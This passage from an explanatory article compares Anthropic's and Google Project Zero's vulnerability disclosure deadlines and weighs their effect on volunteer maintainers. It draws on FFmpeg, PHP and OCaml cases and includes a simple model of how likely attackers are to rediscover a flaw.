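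| Anthropic, from 1 January 2027 | Day 30 for high and critical flaws, day 45 for others | Day 40 |

Both organisations make exceptions to these default dates. Anthropic may allow another 14 days if a maintainer is making progress and asks for them. Its deadlines also don't apply to unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner, so curl and radare2 can take longer over those.

Project Zero has dropped the extra 30 days it used to give users to install a fix. Silvanovich argued that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the explanation gives users a false sense of security. Her team also finds several vulnerabilities a week in programs where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. The fixed schedule saves Google work, but a volunteer who needs three more weeks is much less likely to get them.

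Project Zero consulted the companies and projects to which it reports the most vulnerabilities. Some feared that shortening the deadline immediately would expose users while vendors were still learning to work faster. They also warned that vendors might fix bugs with deadlines before more dangerous bugs that had none, or might stop trying to meet a deadline they thought impossible. Project Zero therefore chose to shorten the deadline in stages. Silvanovich didn't say whether any of those consulted were volunteers.

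Anthropic's main reason for shorter disclosure windows is that different AI systems increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw is less likely to stay private for 90 days. It accepted that shorter windows "may put more pressure on software maintainers" and promised to keep sending patches where it could.

Whether a shorter window makes users safer depends on how maintainers respond. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker independently discovers a secret flaw. The chance that one has found it is about 26% after 30 days and about 60% after 90. If a company responds to a 30-day deadline by finishing the fix in time, its users are much safer. If a volunteer still needs 90 days, every attacker gets the details on day 30, and users stay exposed for another 60 days.

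The rate of rediscovery matters too. If the chance that an attacker finds a given flaw is only 0.1% per day, attackers will find about 9% of flaws within 90 days, and secrecy protects users quite well. Nobody has published a reliable rate for FFmpeg.

Some evidence suggests that attackers need less information than they used to. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, reported that about ten minutes after developers shared a security patch for discussion, his website began receiving probes for that type of flaw. He wrote that such discussions normally take a few days and that a release within a week or two is reasonable. Such probes are common, so the timing could have been partly coincidence.

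Madhavapeddy also found that his own AI agents could locate the flaw from a rough description, before the public patch was available. He concluded that "just the rumour of a security issue" seems to be enough, in a passage quoted in Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026). According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy wants projects to patch and release faster.

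This weakens Willis's assurance that an early notice of a report is "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". For FFmpeg, the notice probably reveals little, because it names FFmpeg as a whole rather than a component, and attackers already know that FFmpeg has flaws. A public patch reveals far more. Niedermayer named the decoder and credited Big Sleep in his fix for Smush, so anyone following FFmpeg's development in August 2025 could tell where a security flaw had been, whatever Google kept private.

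PHP, the programming language behind WordPress and many other web systems, shows the trade-off between long and short disclosure deadlines. Researchers at the security company Wiz used AI to find a serious flaw in PHP and reported it, along with a related flaw, on 24 August 2026. According to the timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, PHP's developers acknowledged the reports on 21 September and released patches on 21 October, 58 days after the report. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the flaws public two days after the acknowledgement, while a 60-day deadline would have left two days to spare after the patches.

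However, the secrecy didn't last the full 58 days. Willison (2026) wrote that exploits had been circulating since the night before the release because of a leak in the disclosure process. Such leaks become more likely the longer a fix takes and the more people need to know about it. But publishing in September would have given attackers about four weeks, rather than one night, before an official patch was available.

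FFmpeg fixed all ten bugs on Anthropic's published cards within the new disclosure windows. The TiVo bug took longest, at 34 days, but the limit for a medium-severity bug would be 45. Under Project Zero's eventual 30-day limit, it would have become public four days before the fix. However, these ten cases include only bugs that were fixed, and many of Anthropic's reports to other projects had gone unpatched for months.

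Some of those flaws may soon become public. Anthropic said in November that it hadn't published some high- and critical-severity reports that were past their 90-day deadline. It is giving the maintainers another 30 days before publishing them.
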